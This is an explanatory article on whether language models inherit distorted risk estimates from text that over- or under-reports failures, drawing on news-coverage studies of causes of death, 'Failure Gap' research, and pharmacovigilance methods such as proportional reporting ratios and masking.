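# Do language models inherit distorted risk estimates from text that over-reports failures?

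## How selective reporting changes the apparent frequency of failure

Reporting bias is the difference between how often people write about something and how often it happens. It matters for language models because most of their information about the world comes from text. People are far more likely to write about a crash, crime or malfunction than about an uneventful case. A model whose estimates followed the proportions in that text would overestimate how often things go wrong. It is an open question whether models do this and, for many subjects, whether the text over-represents failures.

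In a hypothetical hospital, 10 of 1,000 operations of one kind fail. Patients and journalists write up half of the failures and 1% of the successes, which produces accounts of 5 failures and, on average, 9.9 successes. Someone who knew the operation only from these accounts would estimate a failure rate of about 34% (5 out of 14.9), when the true rate is 1%. This error arises even if every account is accurate, because failures are much more likely than successes to be written up.

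### The rule behind the example

The rule is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Let F stand for a failed operation, S for a successful one and W for an operation that somebody writes up. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for turning one conditional probability into another, gives the share of failures among the written-up cases:

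$$P(F\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(W)}$$

The same formula holds for successes, with S in place of F. Dividing the first by the second removes P(W), and what remains is

$$\frac{P(F\mid W)}{P(S\mid W)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(W\mid F)}{P(W\mid S)}$$

In words, the odds of failure in the text equal the true odds times the reporting ratio, which is the chance that someone writes up a failure divided by the chance that someone writes up a non-failure. At the hospital the true odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The reporting ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.01, which is 50. The odds in the text are therefore 50 to 99, and 50 out of 149 is the 34% from before. (If one failure can generate many articles, the average number of accounts per case takes the place of the two chances, and the rule still holds.)

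The distortion depends only on the ratio between the share of failures that people report and the share of successes they report. If people wrote up 5% of failures and 0.1% of successes, instead of 50% and 1%, there would be a tenth as much text, but a true failure rate of 1% would still look like 34%. Collecting more text of the same kind therefore does not correct the distortion. The ratio multiplies the odds of failure, not the percentage, so its effect depends on the true failure rate. With a reporting ratio of 50, a failure that happens once in 100,000 operations looks like one in about 2,000, which is fifty times too high but still small. A failure rate of 10% looks like 85%.

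The ratio can also fall below 1. If the hospital's own brochures describe half of the successes and 1% of the failures, failures make up about 0.02% of the brochure cases, or one in 5,000. When the brochures are pooled with the earlier accounts, failures again make up 1% of the cases. These numbers were chosen so that the two skews cancel, but real training text does mix sources that skew in different directions.

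Dividing the odds of failure in the text by the reporting ratio would correct the skew. But that ratio depends on the share of successes that were written up, and calculating that share requires the total number of successes, which the text does not contain.

The missing number is the denominator, the number of times the event could have occurred (here, 1,000 operations). The base rate is the share of those times that it did occur (here, 1%). Coverage is how often a given body of text mentions the risk (here, 5 accounts of failure). Anyone with the text can count coverage, but they can't work out the base rate from coverage alone.

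In real cases nobody knows the exact base rate, so an estimate has to be judged against a reference figure, the best available measured rate. If the hospital's register missed two of the ten failures, the reference figure would be 0.8%, and a correct estimate of 1% would look slightly too high. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A surgeon would be well calibrated in telling each of the 1,000 patients that the risk is 1%, but not in telling them it is 34%.

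### How a language model gets its estimates

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developers have it assign a probability to every possible next word throughout an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) classes this as estimating a distribution, where the ideal model reproduces the frequencies of the text. Suppose a model learned only from the hospital accounts, and each of them began "The operation was a". Given those words, the ideal model would assign a probability of about 34% to "failure". That would be exactly right as a forecast of the text, but right about operations only if the accounts were faithful and came in the same proportions as the outcomes. Real training text is far more varied, and outsiders cannot simply count the reporting ratio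 in it because, as *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) points out, the makers of the main proprietary models do not disclose its composition.

Post-training turns this predictor of text into something that answers questions. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses to instructions. Then they usually add reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a higher score more likely. The scores often come from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Wagner and Abend observe that this process rewards single responses rather than a distribution of them, so the best policy is always to name the most likely outcome. A model asked to guess how the next operation will go should therefore answer "success" whether its estimated risk of failure is 1% or 34%, and the answer doesn't reveal which. Asking it to state the risk as a percentage is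 a different task. Post-training can also introduce bias. If raters preferred cautious answers, for instance, stated risks could rise regardless of how the news reports failures.

### The parallel with drug safety

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, has worked with skewed reports for more than half a century. Clinical trials are not enough on their own, the World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Regulation and Prequalification*, because they follow a fairly small, selected group of people for a short time, and some side effects appear only once a broad population uses the drug. The field took shape after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in the early 1960s in about 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it, according to *Unmasking the risk*. WHO's international programme dates from 1968. Much of the evidence consists of spontaneous reports of suspected reactions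 from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The FDA, the American regulator, was receiving about 6 million reports a year on drugs, devices, foods and other products it regulates when it began merging its databases in 2026.

These reports have the hospital problem in an extreme form. Hardly anyone writes to a regulator about a pill that did no harm, so nearly every report in the database describes a failure, however safe the drug is, and the number of people who took it is missing. The FDA therefore tells users that reports cannot establish how often a reaction occurs. They also do not prove that the drug caused it. The chance of a report also depends on factors unrelated to the drug's effects. The FDA names publicity and the time a product has been on the market, and *Signal Detection of Depression and Suicidality Associated with Finasteride and Dutasteride* adds that severe or unusual events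 are more likely to be reported. Drug-safety specialists can still get useful warnings from these reports, mostly by comparing them with other reports.

The analogy is limited because a safety officer can open the database, remove duplicates and read a single case. In a language model, training combines the influence of these accounts with that of textbooks, statistics and fiction in billions of numbers, so researchers have to infer the effect of any one kind of text from the model's answers.

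### Three questions that need separate answers

The worry that models inherit distorted risk estimates combines three claims, and each could be true without the next.

Checking whether the text over-reports failures requires a count of mentions and a reference figure for the actual failure rate, but no language model. In the invented case, the text inflates the odds of failure by a factor of 50.

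A language model trained on the hospital's register as well as the accounts might have learned the 1% figure and avoided the skew. Or the model might associate the operation with disaster as strongly as the accounts do.

The copied skew may affect some of a model's answers and not others. A model can complete stories about the operation with too many failures and still give the correct rate of about 1% when a patient asks for it. In principle, it could also give the correct rate but advise the patient as though failure were common.

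Suppose a model estimates that an operation fails 5% of the time at a hospital where the true rate is lower. The model could have copied a skew in its training text, but it could equally be repeating an outdated statistic or guessing because it knows little about the operation. To attribute the error to skewed reporting, researchers have to show that the model's errors are larger where the reporting is more lopsided.

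### What one might expect models to do

Pretraining rewards models for learning how often things are mentioned, so they may misjudge how often those things happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, warned early on that reporting bias could mislead software that gathers facts from text. In a collection of about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" occurred nearly four times as often as "breathed". They explained this by saying that writers leave out what readers can take for granted and dwell on what interests them. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time were better at judging common things that people rarely mention, but overrated very rare ones, amplifying the bias already in their training text.

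Those models are old, but *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that larger ones have solved the problem. The paper examines models that handle both images and text, and finds that people writing captions seldom count objects or say where they are relative to each other. More data and larger models did not make up for this gap, but captions collected with instructions to include such details did. The study concerns missing skills, not inflated risks, so it supports only the general point that more text written under the same habits leaves out the same things.

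In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) had six models rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with an expert index. Every model rated most countries as less free than the experts did, and the gap was largest for countries with the freest press. The researchers suspect that free countries publish more criticism of themselves, which then ends up in the training data. That would be a case of selective reporting distorting models' estimates, but they did not test this explanation.

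More news coverage does not always lead a model to give a higher estimate of risk. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared 22 countries whose English-language news coverage per conflict event differed by a factor of up to 224. Two older models had to predict, from only a country and a period, whether deaths in fighting would rise by more than 30%. Llama 3.3 answered yes in all 210 cases from the least covered countries, where 53 such rises occurred. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the most covered countries, where 5 occurred. Llama's answers look like an overestimate of risk in the countries with the least news. GPT-4o's answers are harder to interpret, because a model that correctly put the risk at 4% would also answer no every time.

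An optimist would expect models to learn the published statistics and discount the news. Training text includes registers, official tables and medical journals, and a single sentence giving an operation's failure rate could in principle outweigh any number of anecdotes. Ordinary prose also contains clues about what usually happens. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", where "but" implies that a dropped glass usually breaks.

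It is uncertain how much models benefit from this. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models on statistics about the American population, scoring them from 0 (no better than uniform guessing) to 100 (indistinguishable from the survey data). On the simpler questions, the best model averaged 41 when asked for a probability. Scores were highest for arrests, census data, education and occupations, and the detailed figures for three of those four sources are on public websites. We would expect this pattern if models learn from published tables, but a check for memorised questions found no link with performance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

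Text may also under-report failure. Most races have more losers than winners, but Gordon and Van Durme counted 66,011 instances of "won the race" and 10,430 of "lost the race". Failure can be embarrassing, or too minor to mention. Even in drug safety, where the purpose is to report harm, *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety* lists fear of consequences and the belief that a reaction was minor among the reasons people don't report. In such a field, a model that copied its text faithfully would underestimate the risks.

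## Measuring how far text misstates a risk

To check whether text exaggerates a risk, researchers define the event, count how often the text mentions it, and divide by the number of times it happened. This ratio means little by itself because nobody knows how often a text should mention a car crash. It becomes informative when the ratio for another risk is very different.

### Crashes on the web

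Gordon and Van Durme published the figures needed for such a comparison in 2013 but did not calculate the ratio. They took American crash statistics for 2006 and counted phrases such as "plane crash" and "car accident" in their trillion words of web text, which dates from about the same year. In the statistics, a plane crash meant any event that damaged the plane.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
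|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The text had about 18,000 times as many mentions per plane crash as per car crash, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two risks. Planes crashed about 200 times less often than cars per mile travelled, but their crashes were mentioned 88 times as often per mile.

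These ratios are only illustrative. The web text covers crashes from all years and countries, while the crash statistics cover one country in one year. A famous disaster from the 1970s can add thousands of mentions to the plane row without adding a crash. This mismatch inflates all three ratios by unknown amounts. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because plane crashes in other years and countries would have to have been about 18,000 times more common, relative to car crashes, than they were in America in 2006. Planes almost certainly get more mentions per crash, but the size of the difference is unreliable. The difference would also be smaller per death than per crash, since one airliner can carry hundreds of people.

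### Deaths in the news

The method works better for deaths, because rich countries record nearly all of them along with their causes. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with that year's articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It covers the twelve most common causes of death plus homicide, drug overdose and terrorism. Together these causes accounted for 76% of all American deaths that year.

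Acisu (2025), a methods document also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, explains how articles were counted. Each cause of death had a list of keywords, and an article counted only if it used them more than once. An earlier version of the analysis accepted single mentions, so it included obituaries that only named a cause of death. Requiring more than one mention often cut the number of articles by half or more.

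Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths on the list and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half. To measure the skew for a single cause, the researchers compared its share of the coverage with its share of the deaths. If cause *i* has *M* articles and *D* deaths, the multiple is

$$\frac{M_i/\sum M}{D_i/\sum D}$$

In the New York Times, this multiple was 43 for homicide and over 18,000 for terrorism. Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths and 2.8% of the coverage, so its multiple was about 0.1. Each multiple depends on which causes are on the list, because the list determines the totals. Dividing one multiple by another cancels the totals, so the choice of causes doesn't affect the finding that terrorism received over 400 times as much coverage per death as homicide.

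The terrorism figure is much less reliable than the homicide figure. Its denominator is 16 deaths, all in the United States, but the articles included reports of terrorism in foreign conflicts, and "hostage" was one of the keywords. If the death count had included 5,000 victims abroad, the multiple would have been about 60. The homicide search was broad too, because keywords such as "assault" and "shooting" also match articles about crimes in which nobody died.

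The choice of newspapers seems to matter less. The three outlets have different politics but divide their coverage in similar proportions. When Acisu repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources, cancer and COVID-19 took up more of the coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall pattern remained.

Calvin Isch's *Death in the news* covers a longer period, comparing monthly American deaths from 14 risks with coverage by major US publishers from 1999 to 2020. The keyword searches found 823,406 articles, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Mortality risks blog*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Per death, homicide received about 100 times as much coverage as heart disease, and terrorism over 11,000 times as much.

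For the same two comparisons, the New York Times figures for 2023 are about 450 and over 180,000. Different keywords and outlets could explain some of the gap. For terrorism, the number of deaths must also explain much of it, since Isch's period includes the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. The multiple for a very rare event can change enormously from year to year even if newsrooms don't change how they work.

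Isch also found that coverage of a risk tracked the number of deaths only weakly. Changes in deaths accounted for about 2% of the changes in coverage, so someone who followed only the news would have had little chance of noticing that a risk had fallen.

The measured distortion also depends on how a cause of death is defined. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) counted mentions of the causes behind diseases, such as tobacco and poor diet. Tobacco, responsible for nearly 16% of American deaths, had the fewest mentions, about 169,000 a year. Motor vehicles, responsible for under 1%, had about 982,000. That fits the pattern of the other studies, but poor diet had the most mentions, about 1.1 million. Poor diet contributes to a good deal of heart disease, so the news may cover that risk more than a search for "heart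 attack" suggests.

### Evidence that text under-reports failure

On subjects other than death, there is substantial evidence that text under-reports failures. Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *The Failure Gap*, examined more than 30 areas of life and concluded that people report failures less than successes. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*, participants estimated how often things fail in areas such as health care, crime and relationships, and the researchers compared these estimates with official statistics. The researchers then searched about 2.4 million news articles, as well as social media and consumer reviews, for mentions of failure and success in the same areas. Failures were less prominent in all of these sources than they are in reality. Ritholtz (2026), in a commentary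 also titled *The Failure Gap*, writes that the shortfall appeared in every area.

The participants' beliefs were skewed in the same direction. On average, they estimated that failure occurred 41% of the time, when the true rate was 61%. *Mind the Failure Gap*, a newsletter article on the research, reports that they thought airport screeners missed about 14% of weapons, when the true figure is closer to 70%. They also believed that National Hockey League teams lose 44% of their games, but the average must be 50% because each game has one winner and one loser.

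A general habit of guessing too close to the middle could explain some of this. In a British study, *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, people overestimated the less common causes of avoidable death and underestimated the more common ones. But a pull toward 50% would not by itself turn 61% into 41%, and it would produce no error about hockey.

Reviews measure misstatement unusually directly, because satisfied and dissatisfied customers use the same scale. *Mind the Failure Gap* reports that painkillers such as Tylenol give about half of users no meaningful relief, but fewer than 4% of reviews on major retail sites give under four stars. If a review under four stars is counted as a failure to relieve pain, these numbers imply a reporting ratio of no more than about 0.04. The real ratio is probably nearer to 1, because a buyer may give five stars for a low price and quick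 delivery, and a patient may be content with less relief than a clinical researcher would call meaningful.

The researchers also tested whether skewed text changes what people believe. Ritholtz reports that after seeing glowing Amazon reviews of Advil, participants estimated its failure rate at 7%, compared with 30% before, while the actual rate was 52%. Their estimates improved when they saw reviews or headlines that reflected the true failure rate. This is experimental evidence that the mix of successes and failures in a text can shift risk estimates in either direction, at least in human readers.

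Simple word counts agree with *The Failure Gap*, though some are poor evidence. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020), in *Hidden failures*, report that the New York Times had published about 596,000 articles about "success" since 1851 and about 370,000 about "failure". But a report of a murder or a plane crash can appear without the word "failure", so this count could miss much of the newspaper's bad news.

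Gordon and Van Durme avoided that problem when they counted mentions of races won and lost. Most of the shortage of losers can't be explained by people saying that they took part rather than that they lost, because neutral phrases such as "entered the race" and "ran in the race" occurred only 22,512 times in total, about a third as often as "won the race". The Academy Awards show a similar pattern. "Won the academy award" was over three times as common as "nominated for the academy award", even though nominees far outnumber winners.

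Academic writing, another large source of training text, is also skewed. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles. Of those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% had abstracts that reported only null results, in which researchers looked for an effect and found no statistically significant one. Political scientists' hypotheses are probably not right that often, which suggests that null results are underreported.

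### Why the findings differ

The mortality studies compare one bad outcome with another, while *The Failure Gap* compares failures with successes in the same area of life. So a newspaper could easily give terrorism thousands of times as much coverage per death as heart disease and also print more about businesses that thrive than about those that close.

Calling heart disease "underrepresented" can mislead. The news gives it too little space relative to other causes of death. But newspapers write even less about people who had no heart trouble that year, so heart disease may well be over-reported compared with healthy hearts. A model that copied the news could rank heart disease too low among causes of death and still overstate a healthy person's chance of dying from it.

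Rarity may explain more of the disagreement, since writers tend to leave out what readers expect. Gordon and Van Durme found "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time", and many more references to a plane that crashed than to a plane that landed. In both cases, failure is the less likely outcome. Writers who always favoured the less likely outcome would also over-report wins in races with twenty runners and successes in any field where most attempts fail.

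A news outlet that only wanted to be useful might skew its coverage in much the same way. Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *What is Newsworthy?*, model a benevolent outlet whose audience has to make an effort to take in each report. They find that such an outlet should be more likely to report an event if the audience's forecast would score badly under a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading forecasts against what happened. Events that almost nobody expected fit this description. The rule predicted many features of American television news. Some of the skew in the mortality figures may thus come from good reporting, but it would distort a frequency estimate just as much as skew from sensationalism would.

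Rarity can't explain every case. Half of all hockey results are losses, and painkillers fail about half of the time, so success isn't the exception in either case. Here the motives of the people who know about the failure seem to matter. *The Failure Gap* says that the people with the best information about a failure tend to have the strongest motive to hide it. An airline cannot hide a plane crash, which has witnesses, investigators and grieving relatives, but often only the dieter knows that a diet has failed.

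Embarrassment explains only part of this reluctance. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach had people play an anonymous game with three boxes, which held a one-cent loss, a 20-cent win and an 80-cent win. Players learned where the loss and the 20-cent win were, and could tell the next player one of the two locations. The location of the loss was more helpful, since anyone who avoided that box was certain to win something. Across several such experiments, people shared failures too rarely, apparently because they did not realise that a failure contains useful information.

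The skew can reverse when people become less reluctant to speak. After the #MeToo movement encouraged people to talk about sexual misconduct, participants in the *Failure Gap* studies overestimated how common it was. *Mind the Failure Gap* notes that the same participants underestimated heart disease and cancer among women.

If these explanations are right, text should exaggerate harms that are rare, dramatic and hard to conceal, and understate failures that are common, private or embarrassing. Many subjects involve both. Surgery, for example, leads to some deaths that make headlines and some disappointing results that patients never mention. Nobody has tested the rule on enough subjects to predict whether text will exaggerate or understate the risk in a new one, so researchers have to measure it each time.

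### How counts go wrong

Keyword searches can miscount coverage because words are ambiguous. Acisu had to exclude articles that mention golf from the search for "stroke". The published search for heart disease also has a typing error, "hease" instead of "disease" in one place, so it would miss an article that repeated the phrase "heart disease" but used no other cardiac term. Such an error is unlikely to explain a tenfold shortfall in coverage, but it shifts the result in the direction the researchers expected, where mistakes are hardest to notice. Our World in Data also had to correct its death figures. It had counted drug overdoses twice, once on their own and once as accidents, and the correction lowered the share of accidents from 9.5% to 7.8%.

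Some text doesn't describe real events. When Gordon and Van Durme used software to extract general facts from text, repeated mentions of the film *True Lies* produced the claim that lies may be true, and the idiom "when pigs fly" produced the claim that pigs may fly. Crime novels are a bigger problem for measuring risk, because fictional murders increase how often text mentions murder without increasing the number of deaths.

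Duplicates are harder to judge. News sites sometimes publish one article at several addresses, and song lyrics appear all over the web. A researcher who wants to know how many real events someone wrote about should count each story once, but one who wants to know what a model learned from should include any extra copies that remained in the training data. Developers usually remove many duplicates before training, so the right number for a model is often between one and the number of copies online.

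The choice of news archive can change the measured coverage of a risk. Pilar and colleagues found that coverage of the causes of death they studied rose steadily in one news database, Media Cloud, and stayed fairly stable in another, Nexis Uni. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) compares two far larger collections, each with about 100 million articles from the same six months. The collections shared 4,626 websites, and one site was among the ten largest in both. *Infini-News* (2026) makes 1.3 billion articles from the Common Crawl collection searchable, which makes counting much easier, but it has the same bias toward outlets with machine-readable news feeds. Repeating a count in a second archive is an easy way to find out how much the result depends on the first.

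A better design starts from the events and looks for the articles. In *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors*, researchers in India interviewed bereaved families about 155 suicide deaths, of which newspapers had reported 61, or 39%. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, cites a study in which only about 1% of suicides in Australia reached the media. The methods differ, but the contrast suggests that the chance of a suicide being covered can vary greatly between countries. This design leaves little doubt about which events the articles describe, and it directly estimates the share of events that are reported, which is one half of the reporting ratio. Estimating the other half would require sampling cases in which nothing happened and searching for articles about them.

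Even a perfect count of the news would not describe a model's training text, which also contains encyclopedias, textbooks, advertising, forums and fiction. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) shows that a collection of web pages called OpenWebText leaned heavily towards current American news, while a broad crawl of British websites contained a lot of commercial promotion, and Wikipedia had more about films, species and places. News can still be the most common genre, as it was in all seven collections of South Slavic web text in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026). Sport was the leading news topic in most of those collections, so a lot of that news is about winning and losing matches and has little to do with disasters.

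The overall distortion in a corpus is easy to calculate if one knows the proportions of each kind of text. Suppose that a tenth of what a corpus contains about causes of death is news that gives homicide 43 times its share of deaths, and that the rest gives homicide exactly its share. The whole corpus would then give homicide about five times its share (0.1 × 43 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.2). *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced one tool for finding the proportions, which sorts web pages by topic and format, and used it to label a training corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With such labels, researchers could count mentions separately in news, fiction and reference works and weight each count by the amount of text.

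Even then, a report of a single killing and an encyclopedia's statement of the national homicide rate would count as one mention each.

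## How drug-safety monitoring reads reports that lack a denominator

Every report in a drug-safety database concerns a suspected harm to a patient, so an analyst doesn't have to separate real cases from mentions in films and idioms. But the reports still lack a denominator. Since the late 1990s, drug-safety specialists have increasingly dealt with this by checking whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs, rather than trying to estimate how often the drug causes it.

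### From a patient to a database

When a patient gets a rash after starting a new drug, the regulator will hear about it only if the patient or her doctor notices the rash, suspects the drug and sends a report. Bai (2025) explains in *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System* that most major regulators require manufacturers to pass on the suspected reactions they learn of, but that doctors and patients usually report by choice.

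The FDA kept American reports on drugs in a database called FAERS until it was merged in 2026. European reports enter a system called EudraVigilance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has regularly forwarded them to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. VigiBase held over 40 million reports by the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*, a profile of the database.

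*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes how cases are lost or changed between the drug reaction and the coded report. Some reactions can be missed because they show up only in specialised tests. Coders translate submitted reports into terms from a standard medical dictionary, and they don't always choose the same term. Some have mistaken delirium for delusion because the spellings are similar in Italian.

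The database can't give an incidence, the rate of new cases among a drug's users, because it lacks the number of users and contains an unknown fraction of the cases. Thirty reports could come from 30 reactions among 300 users, a risk of 10%, or from 3,000 reactions among 10 million users, a risk of 0.03%.

### The two-by-two table

Disproportionality is the degree to which people report a drug and an event together more often than expected. To measure it, analysts sort all the reports in a database into four groups, according to whether they mention the drug and whether they mention the event. In this invented example, 30 of the 1,000 reports about the drug mention the event, compared with 300 of the 99,000 reports about all other drugs.

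| | Event of interest | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 300 | *d* = 98,700 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the other reports:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}=\frac{30/1{,}000}{300/99{,}000}=9.9$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

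$$\mathrm{ROR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{30\times 98{,}700}{970\times 300}\approx 10.2$$

The two ratios have similar values when the event makes up a small share of both sets of reports. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* favors the ROR because it lets analysts treat the database as a source of data for a case-control study, which compares people who had an event with people who did not.

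The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports one would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The event appears in 330 of the 100,000 reports, so 1,000 reports about any drug should contain about 3.3 of them. The IC compares this expected number, *E*, with the 30 that arrived:

$$\mathrm{IC}=\log_2\frac{a+0.5}{E+0.5}=\log_2\frac{30.5}{3.8}\approx 3.0$$

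Each point on this scale means a doubling, so an IC of 3 means about eight times the expected number. Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts makes little difference here, but it keeps very small counts from producing a high IC. For example, one report when 0.01 are expected is a hundred times the expected number, but its IC is only about 1.6.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the usual thresholds. For the PRR, analysts commonly require a value of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the gap) of at least 4. For the ROR, they check that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 1, and for the IC, that it is above 0. A drug-event pair that passes is called a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a full signal only if other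 evidence, especially a clinician's review of the reports, suggests a new and possibly causal link worth following up.

The choice among these statistical methods hardly matters in practice. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (2015) tested 15 versions of them on 220 products in seven databases. The threshold strongly affected how well a method could perform, and the formula had no appreciable effect.

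### What the comparison cancels

The hospital example had a single reporting ratio, for failures against non-failures. A comparison of two drugs has two. Ghosh and Dewanji (2012), in *Effect of reporting bias in the analysis of spontaneous reporting data*, derive a relationship that one can rearrange as

$$\mathrm{ROR}=\mathrm{OR}\times\frac{\text{reporting ratio for the drug}}{\text{reporting ratio for the other drugs}}$$

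Here OR is the true odds ratio, the odds of the event among patients taking the drug divided by the odds among patients taking the other drugs. A "non-failure" is a patient who did not have this event but may have reported something else. If the two reporting ratios are equal, they cancel and the ROR equals the true odds ratio, so the method can work without a denominator even though nobody knows either reporting ratio.

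Some reporting habits have little or no effect on these ratios. If doctors became half as likely to report anything about the drug, it would have 15 cases of the event in 500 reports, which is still 3%, and the PRR would stay at 9.9. If they became half as likely to report the event, whatever the drug, the 30 cases would fall to 15 and the 300 to 150. The ROR would not change, and the PRR would rise only from 9.9 to 10.0.

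A reporting habit specific to one drug and one event together doesn't cancel out, and it can be large enough to determine the result. Ghosh and Dewanji used FDA reports about liver transplant patients to compare the drug Prograph with other drugs. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) for transplant rejection was 0.98, which looks like no association. They then varied a single number summarizing how reporting depends on the drug and the reaction. Across the range they tried, the true information component (IC) could be anything from 3.31 to −1.26, meaning that patients on the drug might have had about ten times as many rejections as expected, or fewer than half.

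### Publicity and masking

Suppose a television programme links the drug in the table to the event, and doctors who used to ignore such cases start to report them. The 30 reports become 90, the drug's total rises to 1,060, and the PRR rises from 9.9 to 28, although the risk to patients hasn't changed. Drug-safety specialists call this notoriety bias. A confidence interval doesn't correct for it, because the interval accounts only for chance. After the programme, the interval would run from about 22 to 35, which excludes the earlier value.

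Reports linking the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism rose in a similar way. Fusaroli and colleagues found one such report in VigiBase up to 1998, where they would have expected 0.03, and 42 in 1999, where they would have expected 0.4. In between, a journal published fraudulent research, since retracted, that linked the vaccine to autism. Reports of autism after other vaccines also rose.

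Publicity about one drug can also hide the risks of another, an effect called masking. If a different drug brings in 3,000 new reports of the event, the background share rises from 0.3% to 3.2%, and the PRR for the original drug falls from 9.9 to 0.93. The signal disappears even though the original drug is no safer. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can cause a breakdown of muscle called rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. Those reports hid a rhabdomyolysis signal for the antidepressant venlafaxine until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed them, the signal appeared in the data for 2003.

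A drug's other side effects can mask a reaction too. If the invented drug also prompted 9,000 reports of nausea, the 30 cases would be 0.3% of its reports instead of 3%, and the PRR would be 0.99. A low ratio may therefore mean that the drug is unlikely to cause the reaction, or that its other side effects prompt many reports.

Some disproportions come from the choice of comparison and have little to do with reporting habits. Growth retardation appears in three times as many polio vaccine reports as expected, 36 against 11, but the vaccine goes mostly to small children, the age group in which doctors notice growth problems. Among children under two, Fusaroli and colleagues counted 34 reports against an expected 31. The most extreme ratio in their paper is for lanadelumab, a treatment for hereditary angioedema, which had 1,707 reports of that disease against an expected 0.6.

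### Stimulated and precautionary reports

Stimulated reporting is reporting prompted by something other than the reaction itself, such as a regulator's warning, a lawsuit or a company's contact with its customers. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, for the cancer drug docetaxel, when they expected 101. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and "injury". That combination occurred only six other times in VigiBase. The reports probably came from a single lawsuit, and without them there were 67 reports, fewer than the 97 expected.

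Companies also report events that they have no particular reason to blame on their product. Under European guidelines, they should treat an event as a suspected reaction if they can't rule out a causal link, and they learn of many deaths and hospital stays through their patient support programmes. In *When More Is Less*, Klein, Scholl and colleagues used software to find such "precautionary reports" for three drugs in the Dutch national database. These reports made up 89%, 79% and 59% of all reports about the three drugs.

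Removing the weak reports eliminated 154 signals, including spurious ones for "euthanasia" and "hospice care". It also revealed 29 new signals, of which 21 seemed to deserve a closer look. The researchers chose drugs for their many reported deaths, so most drugs probably have a smaller share of such reports. Still, for these drugs, the weak reports changed which dangers the database appeared to show.

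### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions.

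The share of drug reactions that are reported varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of severe skin reactions. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) estimated that between 0.01% and 44% of statin reactions were reported to the FDA's database, depending on the reaction. Anyone who used report counts to compare how common two statin reactions are could therefore be wrong by a factor of several thousand.

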